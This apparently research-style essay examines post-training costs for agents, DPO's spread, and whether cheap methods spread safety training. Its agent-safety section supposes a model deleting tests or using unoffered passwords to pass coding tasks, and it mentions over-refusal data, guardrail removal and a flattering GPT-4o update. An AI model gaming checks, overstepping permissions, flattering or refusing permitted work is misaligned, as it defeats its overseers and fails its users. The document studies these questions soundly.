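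The research institute Epoch AI describes a similar change. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. (SemiAnalysis's shares for early 2024 give a ratio of only about 13 to 1, perhaps because they cover everything a company ran, not just the training of finished models.) Reasoning models then let laboratories get better results by using much more compute for post-training. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training accounted for 18 months of its progress.

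Post-training's larger share of the budget is a bigger problem for outsiders because the budgets have grown too. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the 55% share applied to Anthropic alone, its post-training would cost roughly $5 billion a quarter. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with SemiAnalysis's founder, names economies of scale in training as one of the forces concentrating the industry, and reports that the two of them couldn't settle whether anything might counter these forces.

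These figures show what the richest companies choose to spend, so they are a poor guide to the minimum cost of a useful run. A laboratory with billions of dollars will keep paying for minor improvements that a small team can do without. The length of the tasks is better evidence for Lambert's argument, because any team that wants to train agents has to run long tasks.

### Ninety-three minutes per attempt

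Lambert's slides reproduce a chart from Microsoft AI, which measured a million attempts by a model during one day of a production training run. The table gives the median time per attempt and the number of turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the result it gets back.

| Type of task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
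| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If a team runs GRPO on eight software tasks at a time, with eight attempts at each, one update needs 64 attempts. That is about 99 hours of agent time if each attempt takes the median time. The team can run the attempts in parallel, but each needs its own workspace and enough memory for a very long text. In the version of GRPO that TRL offered in March 2026, the update had to wait for the slowest attempt. Hugging Face was working on a version that lets generation and training run separately.

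The tasks themselves are also hard to come by. A preference pair is a piece of text, whereas a coding environment has to include the right version of a program, all the software it depends on, and tests that reliably detect a correct fix. Xiaomi automated this work and got it to succeed 70% of the time. For MiMo-V2-Flash, it assembled about 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 others, and ran more than 10,000 containers at once. The model has 309 billion parameters, so at 16 bytes each, ordinary full training would take 4.9 TB of memory, or 62 GPUs with 80 GB each, before any activations. (Xiaomi used a more compact number format, which would reduce this.)

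Some laboratories buy their tasks instead. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, an account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, gives a price of at least $10,000 for one high-quality software engineering task. All of GPT-4o's judgements in the Tülu 3 preference data cost $10,000. 许 also expects the laboratories to spend more than $10 billion on data in 2026. Xiaomi can't have paid anything near $10,000 for each of its tasks, so cheaper ones clearly exist, but building them took a large engineering effort.

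### How quickly the tools arrive

The software, on the other hand, keeps adding new methods after they are published. The table shows when each method first appeared in a paper and when TRL added it.

| Method | Paper | Trainer in TRL | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for language models | September 2019 | March 2020 | About 6 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | August 2023 | About 2 months |
| GRPO | February 2024 | January 2025 | Almost 12 months |
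| On-policy distillation | June 2023 | September 2024 | About 15 months |

GRPO's delay probably had little to do with how hard it was to program. Few people outside DeepSeek were using it before R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and TRL's trainer followed about ten days later. Distillation took longer to mature. Hugging Face still listed its distillation trainers as experimental in March 2026 but had a stable one by August. The stable trainer matches the student's probabilities to the teacher's over the whole vocabulary, processing them in pieces to save memory, and uses vLLM to generate the student's answers.

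The first row shows why such dates should be read with caution. PPO was in a free library for three years before DPO, but very few small teams got good results from it. GRPO is easier to start with. Hugging Face's introductory example takes about ten lines of code to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on a public set of maths problems, using a ready-made function to check the answers. A model of that size needs around 8 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, so even full training fits on a single GPU with room left for generating answers.

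A team can also rent the training infrastructure, which is the difficult part. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker runs customers' training loops on the company's own GPUs. In its comparison, Hugging Face rates the burden of managing Tinker's infrastructure as low, the same as TRL's, and notes that Tinker can handle large models but trains them only with LoRA. Together AI offers a similar service, *Together Post-Training*, for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. It lists this separately from an older service that runs ready-made SFT and DPO jobs, so customers who want reinforcement learning still have to define their own loop. Renting saves a team from keeping a cluster running, but the model still needs as many attempts, and the team still has to find the tasks.

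Large developers have also released their own systems. Z.ai publishes slime, the framework it uses for reinforcement learning on its GLM models. Slime connects two open programs, Megatron for training and SGLang for generating text, and Xiaomi used the same pair for MiMo. An outside team with enough GPUs can therefore read and run much the same code as a leading Chinese laboratory. Not every developer releases its framework. Microsoft built one in-house for long training runs, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*.

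The recipe has also spread beyond the companies that started it. In July, six months after Xiaomi's report, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) described merging twelve specialists into a model with 250 billion parameters. In November, *Micius-Flash* (2026), on a lightweight model for engineering, reported doing the same with four specialists. The Solar report calls a teacher's full set of probabilities "trivial to write down and expensive to serve". Micius-Flash keeps the calculation manageable by comparing only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position and grouping the rest. Each prompt goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the amount of scoring, but all of them must be stored and ready when the student needs them.

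### What a small team can still do

Lambert's claim is about complete post-training at the frontier, and it is consistent with the previous section. Open libraries save a team from having to program a method, but they can't shorten a 93-minute task or supply 120,000 environments. DPO was unusual because it reduced the computation needed as well as the code, and nothing published since has done that for agents.

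| Part of post-training | Main cost | Within a small team's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO on a model of up to about 8 billion parameters | Good data | Yes |
| GRPO on short problems with checkable answers | Generating answers | Yes, for small models |
| Distilling one suitable teacher into a small model | Running the teacher | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on a large open model | Rent, and writing the loop | Sometimes |
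| Training agents on tasks of an hour or more | Environments and running time | Only as small experiments |
| A full set of specialists for a frontier model | All of these, many times over | No |

Even the specialist recipe may work at a small scale. Twelve separate teachers with 8 billion parameters each would need 192 GB of storage at 16 bits per weight. If the team trained each one with LoRA at rank 16 instead, all twelve could share one frozen base model, and their adapters would add only about 1 GB. The teachers would also have the same starting point as the student, the condition under which *MOPD* found training stable. None of the reports above tested this, and training twelve specialists would still take far longer than one DPO run, so two or three seems more realistic.

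Shared environments could lower another cost, much as UltraFeedback did for preference pairs. The company Prime Intellect already runs a public hub for environments, and TRL's GRPO trainer lets users plug in their own. But a team that downloads a preference dataset gets answers that have already been generated and judged, while a team that uses a shared environment still has to pay to run it from the beginning for every attempt.

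### Safety training for agents

Recent recipes include safety, but mostly train it separately from agentic skills. Xiaomi trains it on single exchanges, with a strong language model grading each answer against a written rubric and reference answers. Microsoft uses a similar split for MAI-Thinking-1. A post by kenhuangus says Microsoft trained three specialists, one for science and competition code, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined them through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

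This division could leave a gap. In multi-teacher distillation, the kind of task decides which teacher scores the student. When the student is fixing a program, the coding teacher, which learned from whether its own code passed the tests, scores the attempt, and the safety teacher has no influence. If the quickest way to pass is to delete a test or use a password the user never offered, nothing in the method as published would discourage the student from doing so unless the coding environment penalised it. The student may carry over some caution from its safety prompts, and all the specialists start from the same SFT model. Xiaomi found that training on coding tasks also improved maths and general reasoning, so some transfer is plausible. But its published results include no safety benchmark, for agents or for chat.

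To train safe conduct directly, a team needs tasks that give the model a real opportunity to misbehave, and a way to detect when it does. Some misconduct is easy to detect. For example, an environment can record whether the agent changed a file it was told to leave alone. Rare misconduct is much harder to train against. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in one attempt out of a hundred, about 96% of GRPO's groups of four attempts will contain no example of it. At 93 minutes per attempt, finding each example would take about 155 hours of agent time.

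Monitoring what agents do also costs money. Lambert cites OpenAI's estimate, published after a security incident involving Hugging Face in July 2026, that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI can afford this, and a small team could too on a small run. But the long runs that would need the most monitoring are too expensive for a small team even without it.

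Small teams can still study the problem on a reduced scale. With TRL, a team could build a few dozen short coding tasks that lead a small model to edit the tests, subtract points when it does, and see whether GRPO removes the behavior. That would take a few GPUs and some careful programming. Only someone able to run hours-long jobs can find out whether a model trained this way would also behave well in the third hour of a real one.

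## Does lower cost make safety methods spread?

Lower cost helped DPO spread, but it did much less to spread safety training. Small teams took up preference training after someone published a working recipe and the gains showed on popular tests. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests costs about as much as teaching it to be helpful, and open recipes for it exist. Yet for several popular open models, fewer than one in ten of the versions built by other people come with a documented safety aim or measure. Money probably wasn't the main obstacle for most of these developers. Many could start from a model that Meta or Alibaba had already trained to refuse, and further safety training would have done little to raise their scores on the tests that made Zephyr famous.

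### What safety costs a developer

An alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. According to *alignment tax*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, Christiano sees two ways to deal with it. Developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until accepting it takes little willingness. People who expect cheap safety methods to spread are relying on the second approach.

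Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team after Christiano, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments to labellers. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three because OpenAI could reuse its code and data. The performance tax is what the model loses on other tasks, and Leike measures it by the extra computation the safer model needs to catch up. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike gives 40% for a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, but by this definition it is 30%. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, notes that the tax still has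 no mathematical definition, although Leike's measure comes fairly close to one.

DPO greatly reduced the first two taxes for preference training. It did nothing directly about the third, which depends mostly on the data.

For ordinary helpfulness, the performance tax was negative from the start. People preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, so even a company that cared nothing about safety had good reason to use RLHF. Leike adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a product worse for its customers. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more restrictions than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and both rivals became more widely used. The products also differed in other ways, so Leike treats this only as a correlation.

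A model can refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The table gives results for four of the models on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
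|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. The two AI judges in the study often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so the last column is less reliable than the one before it. But Qwen's result suggests that a skilled developer can make a model safer with almost no loss of performance. Small teams have found this harder. The Brazilian and Hausa projects both had trouble with models that refused harmless requests. They lacked a good data mixture and experience in balancing it, which a cheaper loss function doesn't provide.

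### Five attributes of things that spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers identified five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023), a study of solar power in Finland, defines them. Here is how they might apply to DPO and to safety training.

| Attribute | Meaning | DPO for helpfulness | Training to refuse |
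|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Better than what people used before | Higher test scores than SFT alone, less trouble than PPO | Fewer harmful answers, which many users never ask for |
| Compatibility | Fits people's values, needs and experience | Fits existing SFT software | Some developers object to refusals |
| Complexity | Hard to understand or use | One command and a data file | The same, plus a careful balance of prompts |
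| Trialability | Easy to try on a small scale | A few hours of GPU time | The same |
| Observability | Results that others can see | A place on a leaderboard | Mostly harm that doesn't happen |

Price counts only as one part of relative advantage, along with convenience, prestige and satisfaction. *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, a health study that uses the theory, cites a finding that the five attributes explain 49 to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. That range comes from other fields, and five broad attributes are easy to fit to a success after the fact. The table is more useful for comparing methods. DPO for helpfulness and training to refuse are about equally easy to try, and differ most in relative advantage and observability.

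In Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen's survey of 284 people, the preventive side of solar power, its effect on climate change, was the strongest positive influence on the intention to adopt it. They had expected it to put people off, because prevention is usually hard to promote. When it succeeds, nothing happens, and people are reluctant to give up something definite now for an uncertain benefit later. The respondents had volunteered through an electricity company's website and were describing their intentions, not buying anything, so the result may have little bearing on developers, but it is a reason not to assume that people never adopt things for their preventive benefits.

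### Free PPO, with few users

TRL offered a free implementation of PPO for language models from March 2020. If the price of software had been the main obstacle, small teams would probably have been doing RLHF long before DPO appeared.

In 2020 no open model was close to Llama 2 in quality, and a free training library is of little use without open weights. This may explain why few teams used one then. From August 2023, anyone could download Llama 2, a free PPO trainer and a free DPO trainer. A few models, such as Xwin-LM and Starling, were trained successfully with reinforcement learning, but DPO became the usual choice. Open weights made both methods possible, so the preference for DPO must have had another cause.

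PPO was harder to adopt than DPO partly because full PPO needs about twice as much memory, though with LoRA both fit on a single professional GPU. The bigger difference was that an untuned PPO run could easily leave a model worse than before. In Rogers's terms, PPO was too complex, and making it free didn't make it simpler. Even in March 2026, Hugging Face didn't name PPO among TRL's stable trainers, though the library still included it.

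### Five months with the formula

DPO had also been public for almost five months when Zephyr came out. Calculating the DPO loss took the same amount of compute in June as in October, but in between, people gained a good small base model, a large set of AI-judged pairs, a quick test of chat quality and settings that worked. These explain the timing much better than any change in the compute DPO needed.

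The claim that cheap methods spread is more useful if cost means only money and computation. Cost could also include the search for settings, which a recipe removes and which Leike's development tax would include. But if every obstacle counts as a cost, the claim can hardly be wrong, because any method that failed to spread must have been expensive in some way. If cost means only money and computation, the claim fails to explain the summer of 2023.

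Ready-made recipes better explain why Zephyr's kind of training spread, but a working recipe alone does not seem to be enough. In 2024 Hugging Face also published the data, code and settings for its open version of constitutional AI, which some of the same people produced for the same handbook. A course project repeated it in a month of part-time work. Yet nothing suggests that this kind of training became about as common as Zephyr's.

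### Two halves of one dataset

Anthropic's dialogues allow a cleaner comparison because one release contains both kinds of pair in the same format. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removed long examples, which left 35,908 harmlessness pairs and 34,873 helpfulness pairs for training. Anthropic's full release has many more helpfulness pairs, but developers can use a subset. Training on either set would take nearly the same time and use the same software.

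It would also be cheap. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for both helpfulness and harmlessness on 73,900 examples from a different public dataset. It estimates that the whole procedure took about four GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost about $12 at $3 per GPU-hour. If the estimate means four hours on all eight GPUs, the cost would still be under $100.

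It is harder to measure who used the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset and who used the harmlessness half. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports that developers had used the dataset to train more than 240 models on the Hub. That is a tiny share of the models trained with TRL, but many uploaders don't list their data, and the dataset tag doesn't show whether a developer used the harmlessness half. There is no comparable count for the helpfulness half alone.

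### Safety in the documentation of community models

The best available evidence comes from a count of model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected fine-tuned versions and adapters built on several open models. They kept the cards that mentioned training or safety terms and had a language model check what each documented. The percentages below are shares of all the versions and adapters they collected.

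| Base model | Versions collected | Card documents the task | Card documents the training data | Card documents safety aims or measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 1–2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 40% | 13% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,353 | 56% | 24% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 132 | 77% | 43% | 9.1% |

These figures could be too low, because a developer may do safety training without mentioning it. Most cards don't name the training data, so a card that omits safety is only weak evidence that the developer skipped it. The figures could also be too high, because the question was whether the card covered safety at all, and Han and Takahashi's examples include a "yes" for a model whose card describes removing refusals. The judge was also a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and could have misclassified some cards. The true share of safety-trained models could plausibly be a few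 times higher or lower, but the error would have to be very large for safety training to be normal practice.

Surveys of better-known models give much higher figures. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found safety-related content on the cards of 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, although only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. They searched for keywords, so a bare warning that a model may generate harmful content could count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 65% of a sample of 100 cards had a section on safety evaluation, and describes many of these sections as superficial.

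In Chae and colleagues' data, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety information models had, which suggests that users don't reward it. The developer mattered far more. Meta and Google wrote much more about safety than the Qwen team did, yet Qwen 2.5 7B had one of the best results in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests. Documentation can therefore make a model seem safer or less safe than it is, and only tests of the model itself can settle how safe it is.

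### Inherited refusals

Han and Takahashi also tested some of the community models. Seven fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of about three points lower on safety than Meta's own assistant, on a 100-point scale, and one model accounted for most of the gap. Another of the seven, from the Russian-language project Vikhr, scored six points higher than Meta's assistant. Four fine-tuned Qwen models showed no average decline. Han and Takahashi picked these models by hand for variety and instructed every model to refuse unsafe requests, so safety scores could be lower in ordinary use.

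The model with the largest drop, 14 points, complicates the hope that DPO will spread safety, because its developer had used SFT and DPO on an NVIDIA dataset about content safety. The developer may have started from Meta's untuned base model, which scored 17 points below Meta's assistant. If so, the training helped a little but still left the model far less safe than the assistant, which Meta gives away.

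A team that starts from a finished assistant therefore gets safe behaviour with little effort and without applying any safety method itself. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Meta's assistant to write better code, for example, keeps most of its refusals without thinking about them. Safety training may reach most small teams this way. But it gives them less reason to learn how to do that training themselves, and the approach fails if later training erodes the refusals and nobody checks.

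### Why harmlessness data was less attractive

The two halves of Anthropic's dataset cost the same, but they may not be equally good. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, found quality problems and no clear idea of what harmlessness meant. Training on the dataset could also make models refuse too often, and more often for some demographic groups than others. A team might reasonably have avoided it for that reason. But quality was only part of the reason UltraFeedback succeeded. It also raised models' publicly visible scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, neither of which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

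Other developers would not have used refusal data even if it were excellent. *Code Red!* (2025) describes how Nous Research trains its models to follow instructions neutrally and never refuse on moral grounds, because it believes guardrails can block useful lines of thought. People can also use the same free tools to weaken safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable the models' safeguards.

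Unlike most hobbyists, companies with a public chatbot have a commercial reason to pay for some safety training, because an offensive answer can embarrass them. Commercial benefit therefore explains both why companies wanted helpful models and why they trained them to refuse some requests. If that is the motive, we should expect companies to put much less effort into preventing harms that customers and journalists are unlikely to notice.

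Some open developers include safety training without an obvious commercial reason. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a fully open multilingual model, lists about 16,000 refusal examples among the 3.7 million used for SFT, or 0.4%. The model's developers leave most of the safety training to a later stage based on a written charter, and they track wrongful refusals throughout. The refusal examples must have been a trivial part of the cost of SFT, so this team differed from others in wanting to include them.

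### Repairs waiting for a user

Cheap repairs to existing data could also test whether lower cost makes safety methods spread. Goodfire's $30 search found the bad preference pairs in Olmo 2's data, and a similar filter worked on Dolci. Ai2 welcomed the work in September 2026 but didn't say whether it would adopt the repairs.

It's too early to count this as a failure. By early December 2026, only three months had passed since Ai2's post about Goodfire's work, and a developer may well save such a change for its next model instead of retraining an old one. The repairs also have a drawback, since they bring back some wrongful refusals. Nobody knows how many teams have downloaded Dolci and filtered it themselves.

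Han and Takahashi's proposal would be a cleaner test in a year or two. They compare an assistant's internal activations on different kinds of prompt to find a direction associated with safe behaviour, and turn it into a small adapter. Anyone can load the adapter into other models built on the same base, without training, and remove it later. On the Llama models, it raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, with little change in wrongful refusals or general ability. On the Qwen models, the safety gains came with larger losses on other measures. If almost nobody uses an adapter like this, the cost of training can't be the reason.

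### Did RLHF mainly help safety or sales?

Spreading a technique helps safety only if the technique itself improves safety. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended the early work on RLHF, arguing mainly that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can see how these fail, and that more ambitious proposals, such as using AI systems to help people judge difficult work, need the same components. Christiano also thought the work had little commercial effect, because imitation worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF anyway.

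In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and brought perhaps $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano answered that other things mattered much more. He said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and had made it far easier to try, and the public hadn't realised how good language models had become.

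The two then tried to estimate the effect. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that this might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra $10 billion would have three to five times as much effect per dollar as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building human-level AI. Both people were well informed, but these are guesses that can't be checked.

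They mainly disagreed about whether imitation could have produced an equally successful product. The critic cited Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft launched in Bing, as an example of what companies got without RLHF, but that example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano cited side-by-side comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained by imitating highly rated answers and the next with PPO, that showed a real but modest difference. Another commenter noted that the two models might also have had different pretraining data.

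Zephyr was trained with SFT and then DPO. SFT alone gave it most of its quality, which lends some support to Christiano's view. But the SFT data came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Imitation may have worked so well because there was already an RLHF-trained assistant to imitate.

The critic's argument fits DPO well. DPO made assistants more pleasant to use, the most famous early model trained with it had no safety training, and companies now sell it as a service for business agents. Someone who shares Christiano's view could reply that DPO also let small groups study how preference training goes wrong. Razin and colleagues' work on weakened refusals and Goodfire's audits both depended on DPO runs that outsiders could afford to repeat. But Christiano himself counts research only if it addresses a real alignment failure, and making preference training easier doesn't qualify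 by itself.

Whichever side is right, DPO has probably affected the speed of frontier AI less than RLHF did. The leading companies could already afford RLHF when DPO appeared, so most of DPO's effects, good and bad, were on everyone else.

### Methods that can't be downloaded

DPO was unusually easy to copy. The loss is a short formula, the data is public, and a team can see within a day whether a run has worked. The team doesn't have to keep anything running after training. A filter for preference data or a downloadable adapter has most of these advantages, so the history of DPO is a fair guide to how such methods might spread.

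DPO's spread is a poor guide to whether methods that depend on private data or specialist staff will spread. Meta paid annotators to provoke bad answers from Llama 2-Chat week after week as the model changed. Another developer can read how Meta did this, but would still have to hire people to repeat the work.

Other safeguards have to keep working after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses. This only works if the developer controls the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with millions of downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. Developers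 who give their weights away can't use some safeguards, however much they spend. They can in principle train agents to behave well on long tasks, but this is becoming too expensive for small teams.

Expensive practices can spread too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Writing such a framework is cheap, but carrying out the tests and safeguards it describes is not. Public pressure and the law probably did more to spread these frameworks than falling costs did. The European Union and California both require developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks, and Chae and colleagues note that these rules apply mainly above very high thresholds of training computation. Few small teams come near those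 thresholds. The frameworks describe what companies intend to do, so counting them doesn't show how many companies follow through.
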